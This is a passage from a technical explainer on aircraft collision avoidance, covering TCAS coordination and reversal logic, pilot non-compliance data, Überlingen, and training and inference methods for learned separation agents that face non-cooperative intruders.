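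Both aircraft must use the same $\varepsilon$. They can determine it without exchanging messages, using the side on which they are already going to pass each other. The sign of $s \cdot v^{\perp}$ gives this side, where $v$ is the current relative velocity. Both $s$ and $v$ change sign when seen from the other aircraft, so their product stays the same, and aircraft with the same data get the same $\varepsilon$.

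Narkawicz and Muñoz prove that the condition guarantees separation in two cases: when one aircraft meets it and the other holds its velocity, and when both aircraft meet it with the same $\varepsilon$. The second is less obvious, because each aircraft makes its calculation on the false assumption that the other will fly straight on. The proof starts from a simple identity. If $v_o$ and $v_i$ are the current velocities of the ownship and intruder, and $v_o'$ and $v_i'$ the new ones, then

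$$v_o' - v_i' = (v_o' - v_i) + (v_o - v_i') - (v_o - v_i)$$

The first two terms on the right are the relative velocities that the two aircraft planned for. Both point to the safe side of the tangent line, so their sum does too. The last term is the old relative velocity, which led into the circle. If the new relative velocity, on the left, also led into the circle, then the sum of the old and new velocities would too, because adding two velocities that lead into the circle always gives another one that does. But that sum equals the sum of the first two terms, which is safe, so the new relative velocity must be safe.

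In their numerical example, the ownship is 10 nautical miles behind an intruder and flies at about 500 knots, twice the intruder's speed. Without a manoeuvre they would pass 1.96 nautical miles apart, less than the required 5. The ownship's solution is a right turn of about 10 degrees, and the intruder's is a left turn of about 26 degrees. Either turn alone increases the distance to exactly 5 nautical miles, and both together increase it to 6.85. Narkawicz and Muñoz's rule is that both aircraft use the same horizontal direction, $\varepsilon$, which refers to the side on which the aircraft pass in their relative motion rather than the way each one turns. The same $\varepsilon$ therefore produces opposite turns in this overtake and matching turns in a head-on encounter, in agreement with Katz and colleagues.

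The guarantee depends on each aircraft making the full change needed to resolve the conflict. Narkawicz and Muñoz also examined a version of a NASA algorithm in which each aircraft makes only half of the required change in the direction of the relative motion. The aircraft calculate their halves separately, and the two do not always add up to the full change. In one of their cases, two aircraft that both used this version came within 4.1 nautical miles of each other.

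The MVP method fails more narrowly. In one case where both aircraft used it, they came within less than 4.85 nautical miles of each other. Only the weaker property could be proved for MVP, that two aircraft in conflict will pass further apart than they would have without manoeuvring. MVP is fully coordinated with algorithms that aim for the tangent line, provided they choose the matching side.

An agent trained with copies of itself tends to learn only half of an avoidance manoeuvre and rely on the other aircraft for the rest, like the drones in the merge example, so its manoeuvres can fail the independence test. Requiring every aircraft to meet the condition alone makes the manoeuvres larger than necessary when both aircraft do so, but it keeps the ownship safe if the intruder does nothing.

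Neither guarantee covers an intruder that turns the wrong way. The proofs also assume straight paths, instant manoeuvres and only two aircraft. With a third aircraft nearby, the ownship may have to pass one intruder on the left and the other on the right, and there may be no single manoeuvre that does both.

Implicit coordination can also fail when the data contain errors. In *Coordination Logic for Repulsive Resolution Maneuvers*, Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle present a TCAS-inspired algorithm that chooses the direction of a manoeuvre without communication. They state that coordination is guaranteed if the computations and information are perfectly reliable. Suppose the two head-on drones are on lines 5 m apart, but each measures the other's position with an error of up to 10 m. One may conclude that they will pass on the left and the other that they will pass on the right, and their turns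 then cancel out, almost as in the collision above. A TCAS aircraft would detect this disagreement from the other's message, but aircraft that coordinate implicitly can detect it only by watching each other turn.

### One aircraft turns and the other climbs

So far, both aircraft have manoeuvred in the same dimension. An airliner with TCAS climbs or descends, but a drone may have a system that only advises turns. If the drone's turn keeps the two aircraft far enough apart horizontally, they cannot collide, whatever the airliner does vertically. But the drone may turn too late or too little and change its altitude in the meantime.

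*Interoperability of Horizontal and Vertical Resolution Advisories* (Londner, 2015) describes an airliner descending towards a drone that is climbing slowly near the highest altitude it can reach. TCAS instructs the airliner to keep descending and pass below the drone. At about the same time, the drone's system advises a turn. The drone lacks the power to turn and climb at once, so it starts to descend as well.

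To find out how much this matters, Londner simulated several million encounters between a drone receiving turn advisories from ACAS Xu and a crewed aircraft using either TCAS or ACAS Xa, the ACAS X version for airliners. The encounters came from a statistical model of US radar data from 2007 and 2008. As a worst case, Londner made the drone respond to its first turn advisory by changing its climb rate towards the path the crewed aircraft was going to take, without turning.

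The baseline was an intruder that had a transponder but no avoidance system. Against this intruder, the risk ratio was 0.030 with TCAS and 0.014 with ACAS Xa. (The TCAS figure is much lower than the roughly 0.125 that follows from the modelling Katz and colleagues cite for one equipped aircraft. The encounters and assumptions differ, and Londner's simulated pilots always responded to their first advisory after exactly 5 seconds.)

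When the drone changed its climb rate by 500 feet per minute or less, the risk with TCAS did not exceed the TCAS baseline. Above that, the risk increased with the size of the change and the drone's maximum climb rate. The risk with ACAS Xa always stayed below the TCAS baseline, but it exceeded the ACAS Xa baseline even for small changes if the drone could climb at up to 1,500 feet per minute.

Timing explains much of the danger. With the most agile drone, TCAS issued its advisory on average 7.0 seconds after the drone's system did, but only 2.7 seconds after it in encounters that ended in an NMAC. Because the drone took 5 seconds to respond, it typically started to change its climb rate about 2 seconds before TCAS chose a sense. In a typical NMAC, it started about 2 seconds after, so TCAS had based its choice on motion that was about to change.

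Londner then tried responsive coordination, in which only one aircraft has to adapt. Whenever the crewed aircraft received an advisory to climb, the drone behaved as if it had received "do not climb", even if it had to level off. The crewed aircraft had no restrictions and needed no changes. This brought the risk below the baseline of an unequipped aircraft for both systems, at every climb rate and for every size of change, even where the drone had previously been more dangerous than that baseline.

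Letting the drone carry out its turns had a similar effect. Even without coordination, the risk fell below the baselines in every case except one, an encounter with TCAS in which the drone could climb at 1,500 feet per minute and changed its rate by the same amount.

These comparisons slightly overstate the drone's performance. Londner gave the drone perfect data about the other aircraft and capped its climb rate, while the baseline intruder had no special limit. The 500-feet-per-minute figure is also specific to this pairing of systems. Londner warns that any recommendation based on the results must include such caveats.

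### What learned agents have instead

As far as their published descriptions show, none of the learned agents in the earlier sections sends a message that restricts another aircraft's choice. The 2023 agent of Brittain and colleagues receives each intruder's last action, but the intruder can choose differently at its next decision.

Chen and colleagues come closest to implicit coordination with their rule that each aircraft at a merge considers only the traffic ahead of it. But this rule only assigns the roles of leader and follower, and doesn't guarantee that the follower will slow down enough or that the leader is safe if the follower does nothing.

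A learned agent that changes only heading, such as the NASA one, faces the full left-right problem. It can learn which turns are compatible in each geometry by training with copies of itself, because incompatible turns lead to penalties. However, whether the turns should match or be opposite depends on the aircraft's speeds as well as the angle, so an agent trained with one type of drone may have learned to switch at the wrong angle for encounters with a faster one.

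Agents that change only speed have a simpler problem at a merge, where manoeuvres are compatible if one aircraft speeds up and the other slows down. But the four messages in the existing systems restrict only climbs, descents, left turns and right turns, so a speed-only agent could not use them to announce that it is going first or to learn that an airliner is going first.

The agent cannot obey most of these instructions either. If an airliner climbs on a TCAS advisory while the agent's aircraft is climbing along its planned route, the compatible response is to level off. The agent cannot command this, so a pilot, an autopilot or a separate avoidance system would have to do it. In a head-on encounter, changing speed cannot prevent a collision. If two drones 600 m apart are flying towards each other at 20 m/s and one slows to 18 m/s, they still collide, 0.8 seconds later than they otherwise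 would. The fixed routes of the 2020 simulations rule this case out, but an unequipped aircraft could fly down a route the wrong way.

One advantage of a speed-only agent is that it shouldn't choose a vertical manoeuvre that conflicts with an airliner's. Even this has an exception, for much the same reason as with Londner's drone. An aircraft that is climbing with all its available power can speed up only by climbing less steeply. At a speed $V$ and an acceleration $a$, the loss of climb rate is

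$$\Delta \dot h = \frac{V a}{g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 450 knots, speeding up by just 0.1 m/s every second costs about 460 feet per minute. An acceleration only slightly greater would exceed the 500 feet per minute at which the risk with TCAS began to rise. Londner did not test speed advisories, so whether they would cause the same harm is an open question, but a simulation in which aircraft never leave their altitude could not detect it.

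## What did TCAS show about aircraft that do not follow their advisories?

Coordination gives two aircraft compatible advisories, but each crew still has to fly the manoeuvre. In the modelling that Katz and colleagues cite, TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of 8 when one aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 when both carry it and both crews respond. The second crew's response therefore reduces the risk by almost another factor of 8, and both aircraft lose most of that extra protection if one crew ignores its advisory.

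About 25,000 TCAS units were in service by 2011, so engineers could observe non-compliance directly. They changed the system twice because of what they saw. Nobody has comparable records for learned resolution agents.

### How often crews comply

In 2020 EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, examined a year of radar recordings from core European airspace and graded the response to 1,176 resolution advisories (RAs) that each lasted more than 8 seconds. The results appear in *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance EUROCONTROL wrote with IATA, the airlines' trade association.

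The study graded each response in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment with the speed the RA required. Method B allows 5 seconds for the pilot to react, plus the time needed to reach the required speed at an acceleration of a quarter of *g*. It also has a separate category for weak responses, in which the aircraft moves in the right direction but too slowly.

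| | 8 seconds after the RA | 12 seconds after the RA |
|---|---|---|
| Method A: followed | 38% | 55% |
| Method B: followed | 55% | 54% |
| Method B: weak response | 31% | 28% |

The 38% figure is too low. Suppose a pilot who is descending at 1,500 feet per minute receives a "climb" RA, takes the full 5 seconds to react and then pulls up exactly as the TCAS design assumes. Eight seconds after the RA, the aircraft is still descending at about 50 feet per minute, so Method A would count this as a response in the opposite direction. By 12 seconds, the aircraft has reached the required climb. The other three figures are all about 55%, which is a better estimate of the share of crews who responded as the design assumes. Under Method B, 14% to 18% of crews did nothing, went the wrong way or responded too strongly.

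How much this matters depends mostly on the weak responses. If each crew responds with probability $p$, independently of the other, and a crew that doesn't respond counts as having no TCAS, the modelling that Katz and colleagues cite gives an average risk ratio of

$$\frac{p^2}{62} + \frac{2p(1-p)}{8} + (1-p)^2$$

With $p = 0.55$, TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of only 3.7. If weak responses count as full ones, $p$ is 0.86 and the factor is 16. IATA and EUROCONTROL put the overall benefit at a factor of about 5, between the two. The formula is crude because a crew that manoeuvres the wrong way does more harm than one without TCAS. Crews are also probably more likely to ignore an RA when they can see that the other aircraft is no danger. EUROCONTROL found encounters in which vertical separation shrank markedly because a crew hadn't responded correctly, but too few for firm statistics.

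These figures contrast with US FAA guidance from a decade earlier. Rosenkrans (2011), in *Appreciating Value*, summarised that guidance, according to which it had become very rare for crews to do nothing, react late or go the wrong way. The difference is probably partly due to how responses were counted. The FAA described wrong-way responses as "rarely reported", and its earlier monitoring had started from voluntary reports by pilots and controllers. A pilot who climbs at 900 feet per minute when the RA called for 1,500 has no reason to file a report, but radar detects the slower climb. The two sources also cover different airspace and years, so they don't show that compliance got worse.

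### Why crews do something else

According to IATA and EUROCONTROL, the main reasons pilots give for not following an advisory are that they were close to the ground, thought TCAS had malfunctioned, misread the alert, gave priority to the controller's instruction, or were already avoiding the other aircraft by eye or by their own judgement. In its booklet on TCAS Version 7.1, the FAA attributes most cases of no response to pilots who had the other aircraft in sight or were flying parallel approaches in good weather.

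Pilots sometimes have good reason not to follow a resolution advisory, because stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings all take precedence over it. Seeing traffic out of the window is a less reliable reason, because the aircraft the pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the alert.

The advisories caused some of the non-compliance. Version 7 had an RA that announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant to climb or descend more slowly. Several crews in Europe climbed or descended faster instead and lost separation. Designers had also noticed that crews ignored most initial RAs that told a descending aircraft to climb or a climbing one to descend. Version 7 therefore starts by limiting vertical speeds when two aircraft are approaching each other vertically but are still well apart. This advice is easy to follow because the crews probably meant to level off anyway,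 and TCAS strengthens it if they do not respond.

Several causes can combine, as they did on October 14, 2016, when two Dash 8 turboprops met near Sudbury, Ontario, one arriving and the other just departed. The departing crew had given up its instrument clearance to avoid a delay. Both crews received RAs at about 4,000 feet. One captain's first RA was to maintain vertical speed, but the airline's simulator training covered only "climb", "descend" and their reversals. The captain's traffic display was also in a mode that didn't fully show where the other aircraft was. The captain manoeuvred against the RA, as company procedures permitted, and the two aircraft passed 0.4 nautical miles apart at the same altitude.

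From the other aircraft, an intruder that isn't following its advisory looks the same whichever of these reasons applies. The intruder may start to comply two seconds later, depending on the reason, but TCAS has no information about the reason.

### A near miss, a collision and an earlier warning

In 2001 two aircraft nearly collided over Japan, and in July 2002 two others collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. The FAA notes that in each case pilots manoeuvred opposite to the resolution advisory on their display. At Überlingen one crew was following a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

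TCAS gives the two aircraft resolution advisories (RAs) in opposite vertical directions, so a crew that does the opposite of its RA moves in the same direction as a crew that obeys. Engineers call this a vertical chase, and it is worse than if the disobeying crew had stayed level. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute gains 25 feet of separation every second from one that stays level, but none from one climbing at the same rate.

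Controllers can unknowingly lead a pilot to go against a resolution advisory (RA). Most have no display that shows them RAs, so they learn of one only when a pilot reports it, and some pilots report late or not at all. A controller who sees two aircraft converging may then issue an instruction in the opposite direction to the RA. Pilots are now explicitly required to follow the RA if it conflicts with the controller's instruction.

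The weakness was known before either event. Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, gives the history. A European project that began monitoring Version 7 in January 2000 published a paper that April on poor results from the system's new reversal logic when one pilot didn't follow the RA. Lincoln Laboratory, which had developed the coordination logic, had raised concerns about reversals earlier, but too late to change Version 7. In the United States, the FAA wound down its TCAS programme office, national monitoring stopped, and the TCAS standards committee was dissolved in the summer of 2001. European engineers had completed a full proposal by mid-2004. The revised standard came out in June 2008, eight years after the first paper and six after Überlingen.

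### Why reversals came too late

TCAS reassesses its resolution advisory (RA) every second. If the intruder's movement makes the RA ineffective, TCAS can either increase the required vertical speed or reverse the RA's sense, replacing "climb" with "descend" or vice versa. It cannot reverse the sense within the first 5 seconds.

Up to Version 6.04a, TCAS could reverse an advisory only against an intruder without TCAS. Once two TCAS aircraft had coordinated, neither could reverse its advisory, because the designers assumed that both crews would comply. Chludzinski states that this assumption proved false. Version 7 allowed reversals between two TCAS aircraft, but only the aircraft with the lower transponder address can start one. It then notifies the other aircraft, whose RA reverses in response. A change in the geometry can trigger only one reversal per encounter, which stops the two systems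 from switching back and forth.

Suppose aircraft A obeys "climb", while aircraft B ignores "descend" and also climbs. If A has the lower address, its system can switch A's advisory to "descend" so that the two aircraft separate. If B has the lower address, A's system must wait for B's to switch first. The address is unrelated to compliance, so the

complying aircraft's system has to wait in about half of such cases.

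The address rule can't be the whole explanation, because the same geometry also caused trouble with unequipped intruders, which don't coordinate advisories. In a chase, both aircraft stay at nearly the same height, so a small error in either vertical speed determines which one TCAS predicts will be higher. Over 12 seconds, an error of 100 feet per minute shifts the prediction by 20 feet. When the predicted gap is only a few dozen feet, that may be enough to make a failing RA appear to be working.

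Version 7.1 added a test for this geometry, in which two aircraft move the same way with little predicted separation. It also lets TCAS check whether its *own* crew is complying. In the example, B's system can detect that B is still climbing, change B's RA to "climb", and send A the matching restriction. A's crew, which has been following its RA, then gets a new one to "descend", while B's crew can keep climbing.

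### How much a few seconds are worth

Reversals have to come early to be of any use. Suppose both aircraft are climbing at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) from the same altitude when TCAS tells one of them to descend at the same rate. If the reversal comes $t$ seconds before the closest approach and the pilot takes $d$ seconds to react, the vertical gap is at most

$$50\,(t - d)\ \text{feet}$$

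This upper limit ignores the time it takes to stop the climb. The expected acceleration for a TCAS reversal is 0.35 *g*. With that acceleration, going from a climb of 1,500 feet per minute to a descent at the same rate takes about 4.4 seconds. The right-hand column includes that time.

| Reversal before closest approach | Left after a 3-second delay | Upper limit | With 0.35 *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
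| 12 seconds | 9 seconds | 450 feet | about 340 feet |
| 7 seconds | 4 seconds | 200 feet | about 90 feet |

Reversing five seconds later reduced the separation by almost three quarters, to below the 100-foot vertical threshold for an NMAC. With a 2.5-second delay, which TCAS is designed to allow pilots for a reversal, the gap would be about 114 feet, just above the threshold.

TCAS can't reverse an advisory as soon as the other aircraft fails to move, because a compliant crew looks the same as an unresponsive one for about the first 5 seconds. A crew in level flight that responds perfectly to "climb" takes about 5 seconds to react and 3 more to reach the required rate. According to the FAA's table of thresholds, above 20,000 feet TCAS issues the advisory 35 seconds before closest approach, but between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground it does so only 15 seconds before. That leaves about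 27 seconds at high altitude, and 7 near the ground, after a compliant crew should have reached its climb rate.

Surveillance also adds delay, because some transponders report altitude in steps of 100 feet rather than 25. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute crosses a 100-foot step every 4 seconds, so TCAS may need several more seconds to detect the climb.

### Eight million encounters designed to go wrong

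Before the new version went into service, the FAA's technical centre simulated about 8.4 million encounters between two aircraft, and Lincoln Laboratory analysed them. The encounters were of 20 types based on recorded US traffic, and half of them had the aircraft crossing in altitude. Vertical speeds and accelerations ranged somewhat beyond normal values, and the simulator timed the manoeuvres to occur at the worst moment for TCAS. An NMAC here meant a vertical gap of under 100 feet at the closest approach.

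Chludzinski compared encounters in which Version 7 and Version 7.1 had different outcomes:

| Encounter | NMACs that Version 7.1 removed | NMACs that it added |
|---|---|---|
| Two TCAS aircraft, one pilot ignores the RA | 648 | 40 |
| One TCAS aircraft, unequipped intruder | 223 | 18 |
| Two TCAS aircraft, both pilots comply | 0 | 23 |

The first two rows show what the designers wanted. The third shows the drawback, with TCAS causing 21 of the 23 NMACs in encounters that would have been safe without it. International guidelines are stricter about NMACs that TCAS causes than about those it fails to prevent. For every 100 NMACs that would occur without TCAS, it should resolve 90 and cause no more than 2.

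Most of the 23 cases began with an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute when TCAS advised it to go the other way. Stopping a climb that steep at a quarter of *g* takes about 10 seconds, after a reaction time of 5 seconds. Even if the crew responds correctly, the aircraft keeps climbing for about 15 seconds and gains about 850 feet. The new logic misclassified this as a chase and issued an unnecessary reversal. Coarse altitude reports made the problem worse, and in 21 of the 23 cases both aircraft reported altitude in 100-foot steps. Chludzinski expected that combination to be rare with Version 7.1 and did not consider the result alarming.

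In the same evaluation, the percentage of reversals that ended in an NMAC fell in several encounter types with compliant pilots. Chludzinski points out that in nearly all of these types, the percentage fell because there were more reversals, not because there were fewer NMACs. In the types that got worse with 100-foot altitude reports, there were 71 more reversals and 20 more NMACs.

An early draft also dealt with unhelpful reversals between two compliant crews, a problem that had appeared only in simulation. Lincoln Laboratory found that this part made things worse for those crews, so the designers withdrew it. A later draft moved the time window for the first compliance check from 10–15 seconds to 8–10 seconds. The designers withdrew that change too, because it helped in some encounters but did harm in significantly more.

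Version 7.1 replaced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", mainly to stop pilots from going the wrong way. In simulation, the change also removed 60 NMACs and added 17 across the encounters with a non-responding pilot or an unequipped intruder. Nobody had expected much effect, because the simulation included no pilots who went the wrong way. In many of the encounters with a non-responding pilot, the change helped because "level off" requires a bigger change in vertical speed than the old RA did, so TCAS can detect sooner that the pilot hasn't made it.

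### Why the counts are not risks

The counts of 648 and 40 cover only encounters whose outcome changed between versions, and leave out those in which both versions succeeded or both failed. They also depend on how many encounters of each kind the engineers chose to run, and the simulator deliberately produced difficult ones, including some that no collision avoidance system could resolve. The counts therefore don't show that Version 7.1 makes flying 16 times safer when a pilot doesn't respond. A risk ratio requires encounters in the proportions in which they occur in real airspace, and Lincoln Laboratory studied those separately.

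The same goes for weighing the benefit against the price. If the sets with one non-responding pilot and with two compliant pilots had been equally large and equally realistic, Version 7.1 would come out ahead as soon as one pilot failed to respond in about 4% of encounters:

$$608\,q > 23\,(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > 0.036$$

Here 608 is the net number of NMACs removed in the first row of the table. EUROCONTROL's later figures suggest that non-compliance is well above 4%. Neither condition holds, so this is only a rough argument that the trade was worthwhile, but the margin is large.

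A more serious gap is that none of the simulated pilots did the opposite of what the RA told them, as happened over Japan and at Überlingen. They either complied perfectly or ignored it. The tests partly cover the opposite response, because a pilot who is already climbing and ignores "descend" also keeps climbing while the other aircraft is told to climb. They don't cover a pilot in level flight who receives "descend" and starts to climb, which TCAS has to detect from scratch.

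The evaluation considered mixed equipage because Versions 6.04a, 7 and 7.1 would share airspace, and the older two lacked the new checks. One set of runs paired Version 7 with Version 7.1, using both kinds of altitude report when both pilots complied and only 25-foot reports when one did not. Other aircraft in these runs had no TCAS. For lack of time, the runs covered only low altitudes, where alert times are shortest and encounters are hardest.

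A crew's protection depends partly on the other aircraft's software. According to the FAA, the aircraft with the lower address needs Version 7 or later to start a reversal, while the other aircraft can have any version. A crew with the latest TCAS but the higher address therefore gets no reversal of this kind if the intruder still has Version 6.04a. Two companies with different learned agents could have the same problem.

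### What carries over to learned agents

The most useful lesson is that the system must be able to observe compliance. TCAS has a standard for this: a pilot should react within 5 seconds and reach a stated vertical speed. There is no such standard when a tactical agent tells an aircraft to slow down by 1 m/s some time in the next three minutes. The "Level off" advisory helped partly because it made a failure to respond easier to notice. Learned agents tend to make such failures harder to notice, since their rewards favour small changes.

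An agent also has to be able to change its decision while there is still room. Two drones meeting at a merge have more time for this than two airliners in a chase. Suppose both drones are 2 km from the merge when they speed up to 21 m/s, and the ownship later slows to 19 m/s. Ignoring the time it takes to decelerate, the ownship can wait about 45 seconds before slowing and still open a gap of 100 m by the merge. An agent that decides every 12 seconds gets three chances to slow down in that time, but whether it uses them depends on its training.

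The 23 added NMACs are a reason to test every such safeguard on aircraft that *do* comply. This is easy to forget, because the safeguard exists for the ones that don't. In dense traffic the cost could be much higher than it was for TCAS. If an agent checks ten neighbours at each of 15 decisions and wrongly suspects a compliant one just 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in three minutes is

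$$1 - 0.99^{150} \approx 78\%$$

if the errors are independent. Each false alarm can lead to a manoeuvre that the neighbours didn't expect, and then they may look non-compliant too.

The comparison with TCAS is also weaker when many aircraft are involved. Most TCAS encounters involve one intruder and last less than a minute. When there are several intruders, TCAS works out a separate RA for each and combines them by rule. It may tell the pilot not to climb or descend, and it can't always achieve full separation from every intruder. A learned agent may have to deal with many aircraft for several minutes, so reversing for one of them can create a conflict with another. Counts from Lincoln Laboratory's two-aircraft encounters don't show how often that would happen.

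The extra time also has drawbacks. Over three minutes, an intruder may start to comply, stop and start again, and a pilot who hasn't slowed down yet may be waiting for a convenient moment. TCAS also has coordination messages, which the learned agents described so far lack, and only two senses to choose between. Some of those agents choose among many headings, or among combinations of heading, speed and altitude, and these manoeuvres don't always have a clear opposite.

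Überlingen also raises a problem for learned agents that has little to do with reversal. An agent in the tactical layer does the job that the controller was doing that night. If it keeps issuing instructions while TCAS is issuing RAs based on a different picture of the traffic, it can contradict them as the controller did. Human controllers must stop giving an aircraft instructions once its pilot reports an RA, until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. An agent could follow the same rule, but only if it receives a signal that an RA is in progress, and the inputs described for Brittain and colleagues' agents do not include one.

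## Which changes to training and design help?

Engineers improved how TCAS handles crews that don't follow its advisories by rewriting its rules. A learned agent has no written rules, so its designers have to change the other aircraft it trains with, give it more information, or add other systems around it. Most of these remedies have been proposed or tried in simplified settings, and all have drawbacks.

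### Training with a mix of partners

An agent that has only trained with copies of itself could instead train with several kinds of partner: copies, aircraft that hold their course, rule-based aircraft, and a few that do the opposite of what they should. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks a partner $\sigma$ with probability $p(\sigma)$. If $J(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns with that partner, training for the average partner means finding

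$$\max_\pi \sum_\sigma p(\sigma)\,J(\pi,\sigma)$$

and training for the worst partner means finding

$$\max_\pi \min_\sigma J(\pi,\sigma)$$

The two objectives can lead to different behaviour in the merge example, where two drones are each 2 km from the merge. Suppose a gap under 100 m counts as an NMAC and carries a penalty of 1 point. Slowing to 18 m/s carries a penalty of 0.03 points for the 11-second delay, and speeding up carries none. Whatever the ownship does, the intruder slows to 19 m/s in 90% of encounters, stays at 20 m/s in 8% and speeds up to 21 m/s in 2%.

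| Ownship's speed | Gap if intruder slows | Gap if it holds | Gap if it speeds up | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 m/s | 190 m | 95 m | 0 m | −0.10 | −1 |
| 22 m/s | 273 m | 182 m | 91 m | −0.02 | −1 |
| 18 m/s | 105 m | 200 m | 286 m | −0.03 | −0.03 |

An agent trained for the average partner chooses 22 m/s, while one trained for the worst partner chooses 18 m/s and gives way at every merge. The second agent would do the same even if only one intruder in a million sped up, because the worst-case objective does not account for how likely each type of partner is. Worst-case training tends to make agents overcautious, since the most difficult partner in the training set determines how they treat all the others.

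Caution doesn't always make worst-case agents safe, either. Two of them would slow to 18 m/s and reach the merge together, so the training set still has to include copies. With a partner that always matches the ownship's speed, every choice scores −1 in the worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. ACAS X can reach a similar deadlock when it faces several intruders. For each manoeuvre, it takes the lowest expected value over all the intruders, and it picks the manoeuvre for which this is highest. Katz and colleagues show an example with intruders at equal distances on either side, where turning left and turning right look equally bad, so the system selects no manoeuvre.

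*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), which is not about aircraft, considers both the worst-case objective and one based on regret. Regret is the difference between the agent's score with a partner and the best score any policy could get with that partner. A partner that no policy can avoid causes no regret, so it no longer distorts the training. In the merge, however, minimising the largest regret still leads to 18 m/s, so using regret does not necessarily make the agent less cautious.

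The paper also proves a limit on how much worse the agent can do with unfamiliar partners. If every new partner is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one in the training set, the worst score falls by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,T^2\,\|\rho\|_\infty}{2}$$

where $T$ is the number of decisions and $\|\rho\|_\infty$ is the largest reward or penalty in a single step. With 15 decisions and a largest penalty of 1, even $\varepsilon = 0.01$ allows a loss of 1.1 points, which is more than the cost of an NMAC. For an encounter of this length, the proof therefore guarantees little unless the training partners closely resemble the real ones.

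A compromise is to plan for a range of probabilities. *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2020) does this for a simplified collision avoidance problem, where the probability of each intruder acceleration lies within an interval. In the merge example, an agent that plans for 0% to 2% of intruders speeding up would still choose 22 m/s. If the range went up to 5%, it would choose 18 m/s. The designer can make the agent more or less cautious by changing the range, but needs some data on real intruders to set it well.

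Designers can also train the non-cooperative aircraft's behaviour instead of coding it by hand. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), the agent and an adversary take turns training while the other's policy stays fixed, and any reward that one gains, the other loses. The adversary in that study disturbs a single aircraft. An adversary that flew the intruder would probably learn to ram the ownship, so the designer would have to limit how hard it can manoeuvre.

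*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) applies training against adversarial disturbances to simulated drone traffic. Its drones kept collision rates near zero in dense traffic when up to 35% of the position data was corrupted, and did better than a baseline trained without such corruption. But the corruption changed only where aircraft appeared to be, not how they behaved. Fremond and colleagues' resilient agent also trained with faulty data. The clearest evidence for training with varied partners still comes from Zhang and colleagues' foraging game. None of the aircraft agents described so far trained with a deliberate mix of cooperative, passive and contrary intruders, so this remedy is still mostly a proposal for air traffic.

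It would also make training longer. In a run of 2,500 episodes, as in the Frisco study, a partner with a 2% share appears in only about 50. The designer can include that partner more often, but the agent then trains as if contrary intruders were common, which brings back some of the overcaution.

### Inferring whether the intruder is complying

In the table, the ownship gives way or speeds up by 2 m/s even when the intruder was going to slow down. Identifying the type of intruder early could avoid some of this manoeuvring. TCAS Version 7.1 already checks whether its own crew is complying before it considers a sense reversal. A learned agent could use Bayes' rule to apply a similar check to its neighbours.

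Suppose that 90% of intruders comply. At each observation, the agent sees no manoeuvre with probability 0.2 if the intruder is complying, perhaps because the pilot is slow or the data are noisy, and with probability 0.95 if it is not. After one observation without a manoeuvre, the probability that the intruder is complying is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.65$$

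If a second observation also shows no manoeuvre and is independent of the first, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2^2}{0.9 \times 0.2^2 + 0.1 \times 0.95^2} \approx 0.29$$

The agent would now treat the intruder as non-compliant, but it would often be wrong. Of 1,000 intruders, 900 comply, and 36 of these show no manoeuvre in either observation. About 90 of the 100 that don't comply also show none. So more than a quarter of the intruders the agent treats as non-compliant are complying.

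The two observations are unlikely to be independent, because a pilot who is slow to respond at the first may still be slow at the second. In the extreme case, every compliant pilot who shows no manoeuvre at the first observation also shows none at the second. The second observation then adds almost no information, and the probability that the aircraft is compliant stays near 0.65. A realistic value lies between 0.29 and 0.65, so an agent that assumes independence, and therefore uses 0.29, will classify neighbouring aircraft as non-compliant too readily.

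Waiting for evidence also leaves less time to act, although this matters little at a merge. Suppose that the ownship speeds up to 21 m/s and checks the intruder after 12 and 24 seconds, while the intruder holds 20 m/s. To pass 190 m ahead, the ownship must then fly the rest of the way at 22.5 m/s, instead of the 22.1 m/s it would have needed if it had acted alone from the start. In a vertical chase between airliners, however, each second of waiting can reduce separation by 50 feet, and 24 seconds is longer than the entire TCAS warning at low altitude.

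The agent should wait only while it can still resolve the conflict alone. In the merge example, a 10% chance that the intruder doesn't help carries an expected penalty of 0.10 if the lack of help leads to an NMAC, while the penalty for giving way is only 0.03. An agent that had to make a final decision immediately should therefore give way, even though the intruder will probably comply.

The example also assumes that a manoeuvre is visible. An intruder that slows from 20 to 19 m/s is only 12 m behind its expected position after 12 seconds, which is about the size of an ordinary position error. Broadcast speed would help if it were accurate enough. The agent also needs memory of past observations to track how often an intruder has failed to respond. The 2020 agent of Brittain and colleagues cannot do this because its only input is the current situation.

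*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) treats intruder compliance as an unknown in a simplified version of ACAS X. A compliant intruder never accelerates upward if it started below the ownship, and never downward if it started above. The ownship can learn whether an intruder is compliant from its track and from radio calls, which misclassify 10% of compliant aircraft. An intruder that starts below and accelerates upward is certainly non-compliant, but one that hasn't accelerated upward may still do so later. In the simulation, each intruder keeps the same acceleration throughout, so no pilot starts to comply late.

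Work on drone surveillance indicates roughly how long inference can take with realistic tracks. *Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition* (2023) uses Bayesian methods to estimate where a target is going. In one test, the estimated probability that a target was heading for a restricted area passed 50% at most 20 to 30 seconds before the target arrived. That would be enough time for some collision avoidance manoeuvres but late for tactical separation, which should start minutes earlier. Compliance may be easier to infer than a destination, because the expected manoeuvre and its start time are already known.

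### Sharing trajectories and deciding who goes first

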